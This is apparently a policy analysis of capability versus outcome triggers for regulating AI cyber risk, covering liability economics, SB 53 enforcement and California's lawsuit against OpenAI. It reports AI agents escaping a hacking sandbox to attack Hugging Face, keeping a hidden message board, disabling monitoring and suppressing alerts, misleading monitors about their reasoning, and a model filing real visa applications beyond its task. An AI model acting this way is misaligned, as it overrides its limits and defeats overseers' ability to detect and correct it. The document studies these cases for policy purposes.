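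Frazier's approach protects most harmless products, but a tool that tests a clinic's network for weaknesses needs the same capability he wants to control. Giving security professionals wider access reduces the burden on them but doesn't eliminate it, because somebody has to check who the applicants are, and the checks will sometimes exclude an honest defender or admit a criminal.

Outcome triggers can also burden defenders, although less visibly. If a developer has to pay whenever a criminal misuses its model, it may refuse all requests for exploits, including legitimate ones from defenders. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer study a related problem in a model where both courts and regulators make mistakes. When an activity benefits society more than it benefits the company, fear of mistaken lawsuits can lead the company to do too little of it. Safety rules that protect compliant companies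 from some or all liability can then make society better off.

Finding flaws in free software plausibly fits that description, because the resulting patches protect millions of people who pay the AI developer nothing. A developer that knows in advance which safeguards are sufficient might offer more help to defenders than one that has to guess what a court will decide after an attack.

The remaining argument for outcome triggers is that they don't depend on forecasts. A court can examine a loss that has happened, whereas a regulator acting on a test score has to guess what people will do with the model. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* calls estimates of AI risk "highly unreliable", but says capabilities are easier to evaluate than risk. A capability trigger therefore requires an easier forecast than a limit on expected losses would, though someone must still judge whether the skill is dangerous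 enough to justify acting. Waiting for better evidence is reasonable if society can reverse a mistake, but nobody can recall a dangerous model's weights after they are published.

### How liability can prevent harm

An outcome trigger can influence behaviour before any harm occurs. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, gives the example of a restaurant. Sprinklers cost $2,000 and reduce the chance of a fire from 4% to 1%, and a fire would cause $100,000 of harm. Under a negligence rule, an owner without sprinklers faces an expected bill of $4,000 (4% × $100,000). An owner who installs them has taken proper care and would owe nothing for a fire, so it is cheaper to install them before one starts.

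The strength of the incentive depends on what the company would have to pay or do after the harm. Filing a short report after a disaster, as SB 53 requires, costs very little compared with paying for the damage. The reporting duty should therefore deter companies much less than liability does, even though the same event can trigger both. Critics of the economic analysis doubt that companies respond to the threat of lawsuits as precisely as the restaurant owner does.

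Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) explains that this also gives the company a reason to do less of a risky activity. A developer might have to pay under a negligence rule because it left a hacking test connected to the internet, but strict liability would also give it a reason to consider running fewer of these tests.

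### Shavell's four factors applied to cyber risk

In his 1984 comparison of liability and safety regulation, Shavell identified four factors that affect which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company responsible can pay, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to administer.

Liability has some advantage because developers know their models and test environments better than regulators do, so a regulator may require the wrong precautions. But many other organizations also have relevant knowledge. Intelligence agencies know about hostile hackers, and hospitals know which of their machines lack patches. Developers can also miss things in their own systems. OpenAI, for example, took about two months to notice its agents' message board. Liability gives a developer a reason to monitor its systems better, but it doesn't give the developer access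 to an intelligence agency's secrets. A government testing body can combine what these groups know before an attack, if developers cooperate.

Companies may be unable to pay for the largest losses, which is a reason to regulate those risks rather than rely on liability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has $500 million in assets and a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion loss. The expected loss is $100 million, but the company can't pay more than $500 million, so its expected liability is only $5 million. It would save money by refusing a $20 million precaution that eliminates the risk, even though the precaution would spare society an expected loss of five times that amount.

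A regulator could solve this by checking whether the company took the precaution and fining it $25 million if it didn't. The company can afford that fine, so it would rather spend $20 million on the precaution than pay it. The largest AI developers could probably pay for the damage from most cyber incidents, but a start-up could not pay for the damage from another NotPetya.

Liability's greatest weakness in cyber cases is probably that those responsible can escape lawsuits. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan) calls this the "disappearing defendant" problem. Hugging Face didn't know whose model had attacked it until OpenAI came forward. If the model was downloaded, its developer may have no record of the attack. Victims may not know that someone has copied their files.

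The standard remedy is to raise damages to offset the chance that the developer escapes liability. If courts hold a developer responsible in only one of every five cases, Shavell's formula multiplies the damages by five, so the developer would pay $200 million for a $40 million loss. The multiplier restores the incentive only if the developer can pay the larger sum. It could also discourage voluntary disclosures like the one OpenAI made in July, because admitting responsibility would become much more expensive.

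Liability is generally cheaper to administer than regulation, since nobody has to investigate until something goes wrong. In the restaurant example, suppose checking for sprinklers costs $500. A regulator that inspects every restaurant spends that amount on each one. Under a negligence rule, a court checks only after a fire, so with a 1% chance of fire the expected cost is $5 per restaurant. The savings could be smaller for AI because there are far fewer frontier models than restaurants, and tracing a cyberattack to a particular model can be very expensive.

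These factors favour liability in a case like Hugging Face, where the developer has identified itself and can pay, the victim knows about the break-in and the loss is limited. They favour regulation for a large attack by unknown criminals using a downloaded model. Regulators would have to act before the developer published the weights, because afterwards there may be no defendant to sue and no way to restrict access.

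### False alarms and missed warnings

The better choice also depends on how often tests are wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a regulator must choose one rule for a group of new models, some of them dangerous. Each dangerous model causes $1 billion in losses unless somebody prevents them.

Under the capability rule, tests flag 80% of the dangerous models and 20% of the harmless ones, and the regulator restricts every flagged model. Each restriction costs $50 million, mainly because it delays useful defensive work. If the model is dangerous, the restriction prevents the entire loss. Under the outcome rule, there are no tests or restrictions, but the threat of having to pay damages makes developers careful enough to prevent 30% of the losses.

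If p is the share of models that are dangerous, the expected costs per model, in millions of dollars, are:

capability rule = 1,000 × 0.2p + 50 × [0.8p + 0.2(1 − p)]

outcome rule = 1,000 × 0.7p

| Share of models that are dangerous | Missed warnings | Restrictions | Capability rule, total | Outcome rule, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2.0 million | $10.3 million | $12.3 million | $7.0 million |
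| About 2.1% | $4.3 million | $10.6 million | $14.9 million | $14.9 million |
| 5% | $10.0 million | $11.5 million | $21.5 million | $35.0 million |

The two rules cost the same when about 2.1% of models are dangerous. Below that, the outcome rule is cheaper because the capability rule mostly restricts harmless models. At 1%, false alarms account for $9.9 million of the capability rule's $12.3 million cost. Above 2.1%, the capability rule is cheaper because preventing attacks saves more than delaying defensive work costs.

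Changing one assumption at a time moves the break-even point:

- If tests wrongly flag only 5% of harmless models, it falls to about 0.5%.
- If tests identify only half of the dangerous models, it rises to about 5.4%.
- If each restriction costs $200 million because defenders lose more, it rises to about 10.5%.
- If restrictions prevent only half of the loss, it rises to about 14%.
- If a dangerous model causes $10 billion in losses, it falls to about 0.2%.

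Restrictions might prevent only half of the loss if an open-weight model with the same skill appeared a few months later. An accurate test is worth much less if attackers soon have an alternative and defenders haven't used the delay. The calculation leaves out the cost of testing and lawsuits, and nobody knows the real share of dangerous models. It still shows why people can agree that a model is skilled at hacking and reasonably disagree about restricting it.

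### Liability and ordinary security practice

Critics of capability thresholds often argue that the 2026 intrusions had a simpler cause. According to AI as Normal Technology, security practitioners mostly blamed companies for neglecting basic precautions, while the AI safety community saw a crisis of alignment, the effort to make models themselves behave as intended. The essay leans towards the practitioners' view, arguing that OpenAI could have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion with known methods of control, or safeguards outside the model. It also argues that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do, and that policymakers should make this liability clear.

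On this view, OpenAI could tell that a hacking test should stay isolated from the internet without knowing whether the model was Critical. The argument is persuasive for that intrusion. A general duty to contain such tests would have been easier to apply than a threshold for exceptional hacking skill, and it would also have covered Anthropic's misconfigured tests.

The argument is less persuasive for future models because, by the essay's own account, controlling increasingly capable agents is not a solved problem. A developer needs to measure an agent's skill to know whether existing barriers will still contain it. Controlling agents also does not stop criminals from misusing a model, a threat for which the essay recommends stronger defences.

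The essay also concedes two errors: too much confidence that companies would take basic precautions, and an underestimate of how quickly AI could improve at cybersecurity. The first concession weakens the case for relying on companies' self-interest. It doesn't rule out liability, because the essay calls for legislators to clarify who is responsible for an agent's actions, and companies might take more care under a clearer rule.

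The essay argues that there is enough evidence to justify urgent action without waiting for a catastrophe, and that more capable agents will plausibly shift the balance towards attackers. It compares what may be coming to the Morris worm, a self-copying program that disrupted much of the early internet in 1988. The difficulty of profiting from a break-in limits ordinary criminals, but it would not have stopped the worm, because its creator wasn't trying to make money.

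The writers are still optimistic about learning from smaller failures. They argue that "rogue" agents became widely known while they were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks. This supports a trigger based on incidents without harm more than one based on large losses. But such a trigger depends on somebody noticing the incident and telling others, and the public learned about the takeover of the German wiki only from outside researchers.

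## What a regulator must prove to enforce each kind

An authority that learns something has gone wrong still has to prove that a developer broke the law. In an American civil suit, the state generally has to show that each necessary fact is more likely true than false. Under a capability trigger, the developer usually holds most of the evidence.

| What the authority must prove | Useful evidence | Who usually holds it |
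|---|---|---|
| The model could do the defined task | Test scores, transcripts, expert assessments | The developer and any outside testers |
| The elicitation under which it could do so | Settings, tools, number of attempts, refusals | The developer and any outside testers |
| The threshold's wording covers that skill | The framework, and internal notes on its meaning | The public has the framework; the developer has the notes |
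| The developer did not meet its duty | Records of safeguards, the date of release | The developer, though the release date is public |

One recorded success can prove that a model has a skill, even if the model failed many other attempts. But no such record will exist if the developer ran weak tests or none. The regulator would then have to run its own tests, and the public version of the model may refuse to write exploits, or the developer may have replaced the model by the time a case begins.

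Test conditions matter because a framework usually commits the developer to a testing procedure. Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards once a model completes a cyber range in 2 of 10 attempts. The developer records one success and releases the model without them. Months later, a government laboratory gives the same model better tools and records four successes in 10 attempts. This result shows that the model had the skill, but the developer can reply that it followed the procedure. The regulator would have to show that the framework required more thorough testing than the developer did.

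Under an outcome trigger, the evidence is spread more widely.

| What the authority must prove | Useful evidence | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| An AI model was involved | Network logs, malware, records of the model's activity | The victim and the developer |
| Which model it was | Account records, test logs | The developer, or only the attacker if the attacker downloaded the model |
| The model contributed materially | Transcripts showing which steps the model carried out | The developer or the attacker |
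| How much harm followed | Accounts, repair bills, medical records | The victims and their insurers |
| The harm came from one incident | A timeline linking the victims | Several victims, the developer and the attacker |

A state enforcing a duty to report already knows whether a report arrived, but it also has to show when the developer discovered the incident.

The more facts an authority must prove, the harder its case becomes. If it had an independent 80% chance of proving each of five facts, its chance of proving all five would be about 33% (0.8^5). If the developer conceded one of them, the chance would rise to about 41%. Developers are more likely to concede a fact under a capability trigger, because they publish ratings of their own models.

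### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of violating the law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) described the dispute as a possible first test of the law.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model was the first to reach the High level for cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

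OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said it had found no such autonomy in the model, based on proxy tests and expert judgments, including those of its Safety Advisory Group.

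The two readings amount to different rules:

Midas Project: High cyber capability → safeguards

OpenAI: High cyber capability + long-range autonomy → safeguards

Under the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's own rating provides much of the proof the state needs, though OpenAI could still argue that it treated the model as High only as a precaution, without finding that the model had crossed the threshold. Under OpenAI's reading, the state would also have to prove that the model has long-range autonomy, which OpenAI says it has no definitive way to assess and estimates using proxies.

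The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is some evidence of autonomy, but a model can outrank its rivals without being able to work alone for as long as OpenAI's rule requires.

A court would also have to decide what the framework meant. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the criterion did not look ambiguous to him. If a court did find it ambiguous, California courts can read an unclear contract term against the party that wrote it. A safety framework isn't a contract, but the same reasoning applies, because OpenAI alone chose the words and could have clarified them before the release. Courts are also reluctant to punish a company for breaking a rule whose meaning it could not have known, but that defence is harder to make when the company wrote the rule itself.

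OpenAI's explanation might have been a material change to its framework. If so, a passage in one model's safety report may not satisfy SB 53's requirement that developers publish and justify such changes.

The Midas Project's argument about timing is strong, since a company could otherwise wait for its test results before deciding what its threshold meant. A court penalty is less certain, because the state would have to show which safeguards OpenAI lacked, and outsiders can see only what the company has published. OpenAI's framework also ties these safeguards to large-scale internal use, so the state would need records of how widely OpenAI's staff used the model.

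California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has not publicly taken a side in this dispute. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. No penalty or lawsuit specifically over GPT-5.3-Codex is publicly known.

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". With a floor that low, a win for OpenAI's reading would show other developers that vague promises are safer than clear ones, while a win for the state might lead them to promise less.

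The Midas Project made further complaints in September, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian news report. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, provides for a risk level from 1 to 3 in each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The group said OpenAI had not published these levels for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

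OpenAI rejected the group's interpretation. It said its Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the governance framework explained how its practices fitted regulatory requirements.

These complaints are easier to check because anyone can see whether a published document contains a risk level. The state would still have to show that OpenAI had promised to publish the levels, since the company may have assigned them internally without publishing them. The omission alone is also weak evidence of danger. For cyber, OpenAI had already given Astra its highest rating under the other framework. The omission is more worrying for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess separately.

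### Tracing an intrusion to a model

In the Hugging Face case, the victim could see the intrusion in its own systems, but OpenAI had the agents' records. Yet OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. That account appears in the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's November lawsuit against OpenAI.

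California's 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer discovers the incident. To prove that a report was late, the state needs the developer's internal alerts and messages to show when the developer made that discovery.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. Whether it ignored the signs or missed them could decide a reporting case. An engineer who saw an alert and dismissed it arguably discovered the incident then. If nobody read the alert, the company probably discovered nothing, though its monitoring may have breached some other duty. The "reasonable belief" test in Illinois and New York is somewhat easier for an authority to meet, because the authority can point to the facts the company had even if nobody drew the right conclusion.

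Identifying the model involved can be hard even after a developer accepts responsibility. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* notes that the public still doesn't know which models took part, because OpenAI has not named the pre-release one. A California reporting case might not depend on the answer if both are frontier models. The answer matters much more in the EU, which exempts research before release.

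If criminals ran a downloaded model on their own machines, the developer's records won't help investigators, but a seized computer might contain the model's files or the instructions the criminals gave it. Otherwise, investigators may have only the malware, which a skilled programmer could have written without AI.

The developer's records can also be incomplete, so an investigator can't assume that an empty log means nothing happened. OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), which draws on the complaint.

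Material contribution is simple to show when a developer's agents attack a company without human direction, as at Hugging Face. It is harder to show when a model assists a person. Anthropic could estimate Claude's share of the work in the 2025 espionage campaign because it had records of how the group used Claude. An authority would need those records to check the estimate. It might also need evidence of what the attackers could have done without the model. Their previous attacks may be the best evidence of this.

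OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are cases the company itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. An authority seeking a penalty for each violation would want to count them separately, but to reach SB 53's billion-dollar threshold, it would want to treat the damage as arising from a single incident.

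### Witnesses, auditors and records

SB 53 gives California no systematic way to verify that developers comply, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The advocacy group says enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Midas Project's complaints fit that description, because the private group compared OpenAI's published documents and told the press.

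Whistleblowers can supply what published documents leave out. An employee might know that a model passed an internal hacking test the company never mentioned, or that managers dismissed an alert. SB 53 forbids retaliation, but its protection for reports to the authorities covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who saw a model escape during a test might not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments.

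Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* criticizes the threshold of 50 casualties or a billion dollars for leaving many whistleblowers unprotected. The criticism is fair for people who report smaller dangers, but the act separately protects reports that a developer has violated the act. A safety employee who reveals that the company ignored its own framework therefore doesn't have to predict a catastrophe. This makes the protection better suited to capability cases than to cases about small intrusions.

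Employees who suffer retaliation can sue, but the act limits them to injunctions and attorneys' fees, according to Regulatory Oversight (2025), a legal publication. An injunction may get an employee their job back but won't replace lost income, which could be large for a well-paid employee at an AI company.

Auditors could give authorities evidence that doesn't depend on someone risking their career. Illinois requires an annual independent audit (LaRoche, *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, 2026). But auditors who rely on a developer for access have a reason to stay on good terms with it. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors face "soft pressure" to do so (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026).

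LaRoche points out that the three state laws make developers report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence a developer must keep. SB 53's five-year rule for unredacted documents doesn't cover the logs of a failed test. If a company routinely deletes those logs after 60 days, an authority that learns of an intrusion in the third month may have nothing left to examine. A duty to preserve logs would help under both kinds of trigger, since the same logs can show what a model can do and what it did.

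### Powers and penalties

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the act lets the Attorney General bring a civil action, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. The law firm ZwillGen specifies that this penalty applies to *large* frontier developers. Smaller developers must also report critical safety incidents, but the act sets no civil penalty for failing to do so. For a large developer with annual revenue just above the $500 million threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of that revenue.

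The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations. If OpenAI did have to publish risk levels in four categories for three models, the state could allege three violations, for a maximum of $3 million, or twelve, for a maximum of $12 million. New York's law allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The law firm Akerman loosely compares the Illinois act to federal securities law, because the act requires disclosure without deciding which models are good or bad. The comparison also fits the other two states' laws. A securities regulator must prove that a company misled investors or left out something it had to disclose, not that the company was a bad investment. Similarly, a state can prove that a safety statement was false without proving that the model was dangerous, if it can get the facts that contradict the statement.

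The EU's penalties for providers of general-purpose models are much larger. The maximum is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to demand documents and information from these providers and to evaluate their models. For an evaluation, it can appoint independent experts and require access to the model through a programming interface or other means, including source code. This power helps officials establish the first two facts in a capability case, because they can choose the elicitation themselves instead of relying on the developer's scores. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

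A provider that intentionally or negligently ignores a request for information, gives misleading answers or refuses access for an evaluation can face a fine as large as the one for breaking the main rules. The Commission could therefore punish obstruction without proving which model caused an intrusion or how much damage resulted.

California's Attorney General can issue subpoenas and ask a court to enforce them. But according to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. If that is accurate, the state had to sue without much of the evidence.

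Staff also need the expertise to use the information they receive. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* warns that state attorneys general and courts may lack the specialised knowledge to oversee complex AI systems and resolve disputes about them. Deciding whether proxy tests could have missed long-range autonomy is much harder for a judge than understanding a broken promise to publish a risk level, and each side would probably hire experts who disagreed.

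### Official action since July 2026

A coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). In an August letter (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026), the coalition faulted OpenAI for failing to confirm that its testing environment was isolated. It also cited a Reuters report that OpenAI had not noticed the attack for a week.

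Alabama then issued a subpoena, which its Attorney General's Office announced on 24 August in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). According to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*, six of the subpoena's sixteen requests copy the states' letter almost word for word. Alabama also asked for the names of everyone who had raised a safety concern. Those people could show what OpenAI knew and when, but employees may be less willing to put concerns in writing if their names could be given to the state.

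The Federal Trade Commission and the US Senate have also opened inquiries, and the European Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. None of these has led to a publicly known penalty.

The main court case is California's. Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), and sued OpenAI on 16 November. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls it the first lawsuit by a state over the intrusions.

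The suit's two claims rest on laws that apply to any business. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people. An "unlawful" practice can include breaking another statute, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle be relevant to the first claim. Neither claim requires 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage.

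To show that OpenAI misled the public, the state can compare the company's promises about controlled testing with its conduct. The promises are public, and OpenAI's technical report and METR's investigation provide some of the evidence about the conduct. The state must show that a statement was likely to deceive people, but it doesn't need to prove that a particular customer lost money because of it. OpenAI can argue that a promise of safeguards doesn't guarantee that they will never fail.

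The nuisance claim may be harder to prove because Hugging Face is one company and it contained the intrusion. According to IBTimes UK, California argues that unsafe testing has too little value to society to justify the danger it creates for companies, public bodies and anyone who goes online. The state also cites other intrusions, including access to non-public data on Australian government websites in June. These help to show a continuing danger, but California would again have to prove what the agents did in each one.

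California is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted misleading communications. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 per violation, for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. California also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and is asking for a court order on how the company develops and tests its models, which could matter more than the penalties to a company of OpenAI's size.

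OpenAI says the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, also said the company had published technical and independent reports and notified affected organisations, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI's objection has some merit, because a company that searches its records will find more incidents than one that doesn't, and its findings can be used as evidence against it. But Reuters reports that AI companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

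No court has yet ruled on the allegations. If the case proceeds, the state can ask the judge to order OpenAI to hand over the incident records that the state did not get through the subpoenas.

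## Proposals that combine capability and outcome triggers

California may eventually obtain the incident records that OpenAI held back through its lawsuit, but long after the intrusion. Most of the proposals since July would give officials some information sooner by scaling duties to the strength of the evidence. A surprising test result would trigger a light duty, such as a short notice to the state, while proven harm would trigger heavier ones, such as a full investigation or damages.

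The reasoning is that a duty is worth imposing if the loss it is likely to prevent exceeds its cost. Let p be the chance that a warning sign is genuine, L the loss that would follow if it is, e the share of that loss the duty would prevent on average, and c the cost of the duty. The duty pays for itself if

p > c / (e × L)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss L is $100 million. A notice costs $5,000 and prevents 5% of the loss on average, so it is worthwhile if more than 1 sign in 1,000 is genuine. Halting a model costs $20 million and prevents 80% of the loss, so it is worthwhile only if more than 1 sign in 4 is genuine. A capability finding or a near miss that is too uncertain to justify a halt can therefore still justify a notice.

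### Reports before anyone is hurt

Arnold and Llerena would base incident reporting on what an event could teach officials about risk. Developers would report unexpected events, signs of advanced skill in high-risk fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. They would also report the theft of a model or a loss of control, even if it harmed nobody.

Under the proposal, OpenAI would clearly have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion, because it was unexpected, involved skilled hacking and exposed a failure of containment. California officials said the incident did not meet the mandatory reporting threshold in existing state law, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

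OpenAI might also have had to file an earlier report about its agents' message board. Arnold and Llerena would allow relaxed deadlines for many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, so that companies can deal with the problem first. A relaxed deadline could be too slow for agents that rebuilt their board within two days. A simple notice at the start and a full report after the event would suit such a case better. Arnold and Llerena suggest this approach where rapid reporting would interfere with the response.

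They also want more detail than the date and brief summary that the state laws require. Officials would need to know how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, and how quickly the company detected the breach and warned those affected. An agency with rulemaking power could add questions, or stop requiring reports of a type of event once it understood that type well.

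The proposal covers unreleased models because developers are often the first to use their most capable systems and may run them with fewer safeguards. In November, Axios reported that some internal models had concealed how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. Under the wider rule, a developer would have to report unexpected deception of this kind even if it did not show an increased risk of catastrophe.

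*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another revealing but harmless event, which Anthropic disclosed in October. A model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed.

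The White House's new Super Intelligence Force then said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a reporting process. Three federal agencies published voluntary practices for responding to incidents. The disclosure demand is broad enough to cover the Hugging Face intrusion, but unless the government defines "incident" and adds a penalty, companies will largely decide for themselves what to disclose.

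California could also get more from its existing law, SB 53. The Carnegie Endowment's November report, by Ziosi and colleagues, covers choices the state makes in implementing the law, such as how much detail a framework must contain and how officials sort information about incidents. With good sorting, the state could accept many short reports and investigate only the worrying ones. Sorting would have changed little in July, because the law apparently required no report then. A more detailed framework could have helped more. If OpenAI's framework had specified how the company isolates hacking tests, California could have enforced that commitment.

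### Duties during development

Even a prompt incident report comes after something has gone wrong. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to go beyond reporting. The company wanted SB 53 to require monitoring of new models during training and evaluation, to catch serious incidents such as a model breaking into computer systems. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Both duties would apply regardless of a model's test scores or whether harm had occurred.

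That timing fits the July intrusion, which happened during a test. But OpenAI's existing monitoring had missed the message board, so a duty to monitor might have changed nothing by itself. The law would need to set a standard for monitoring, such as a deadline for noticing that an isolated agent has reached the internet.

OpenAI's October blueprint on cyber defence would spread security duties more widely. Governments would require developers, companies that host models, organisations that offer AI products, and users of those products to secure the systems they control. OpenAI argues that this is urgent because AI currently gives defenders an advantage that may be temporary. The rule would have applied to Hugging Face as well as OpenAI in the July break-in. Better security at Hugging Face might have limited the damage, but such a rule could also shift some of the blame for a rogue agent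 onto its victim. Ordinary patching would not have kept the agents in their sandbox, because they escaped through a previously unknown flaw.

OpenAI's plan for a federal law, published in June, relies more directly on capability. According to the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the Commerce Department's testing centre would have to evaluate the most capable models and could recommend safeguards, but could not approve or block a release. An evaluation shortly before release would have come too late for the model that OpenAI was still testing in July.

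AI Central's critical commentary *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* reports that US senators were drafting a bill in September that would require developers to design products that minimise catastrophic risks and to submit to federal assessments. A duty of care like this can combine prevention with liability, because it applies before any harm occurs, while courts often decide afterwards whether a company was careful enough.

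How the bill would have applied to the July intrusion depends on its definitions. An unreleased research model may not count as a "product". A break-in with limited damage isn't a catastrophe, but it could be evidence that a developer handles catastrophic risks carelessly.

Any of these duties also needs a test for which models it covers. Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to direct the Commerce Department's centre to write one based on capabilities relevant to the risks. The centre would consult companies and update the test regularly. Equally capable models would then face the same rules, regardless of how much compute their developers had used.

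This would have made no difference to OpenAI in July, because SB 53 already covered the company. It would matter more for a distilled model with strong hacking skills.

### Auditors and the power to halt a model

Outside auditors could check a developer's tests and containment without waiting for an incident. California's SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Governor Newsom signed both in September and ordered agencies to fast-track them, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

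Both laws increase the supply of auditors, but neither seems to require developers to hire one, since the state's advisers recommended mandatory oversight as a new step in November. The laws would probably have changed nothing in July unless OpenAI had volunteered for an audit.

Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, regardless of test scores or incidents. A yearly audit could easily have missed a message board that existed for two months. An auditor who could inspect internal test environments might still have found that OpenAI's monitoring was too weak to detect one.

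California's November recommendations would connect auditing, reporting and emergency powers. The state would set baseline safety standards, and licensed auditors would test developers against them throughout training, development and deployment. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to the news site CalMatters.

Officials could also order a developer to halt a model immediately. They would need strong evidence that a catastrophe was imminent or that people were in serious danger of losing control of the model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The developer could challenge the order in court but would have to obey it in the meantime. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed.

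A halt is a heavy duty, and this one could be imposed before any harm had happened. It still fits with graded duties because it requires much stronger evidence than a notice does. In July, however, the order would have come after the attack. OpenAI learned of its agents' role only when Hugging Face contacted it, and a 48-hour deadline would have given officials little extra warning. A baseline standard for isolating hacking tests would have applied before the agents escaped.

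| Proposal | What would set off the duty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wider incident reporting (Arnold and Llerena) | Unexpected behaviour, advanced skill in a high-risk field, or a safety or security failure | Not law; California's November recommendations also favour wider reporting |
| Carnegie's advice on SB 53 (Ziosi and colleagues) | The act's existing triggers | Advice to the state |
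| OpenAI's August request | Training or evaluating a new model | Not law |
| OpenAI's October blueprint | Control of a computer or AI system | Company proposal |
| Senate duty-of-care bill | Designing a frontier AI product | In drafting in September; no sign of passage by late November |
| Capability-based federal definition (Maldonado) | Capabilities that the federal testing centre would define | Proposal; a House draft uses 10^26 operations instead |
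| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No capability or harm trigger; the laws set rules for auditors | Signed; agencies are putting them into effect |
| Illinois's yearly audits | The start of 2028, then each year | Law; not yet in effect |
| California's November recommendations | Development for standards and audits; an incident for reports; strong evidence of imminent danger for a halt | Not binding; legislators can introduce bills from 7 December |

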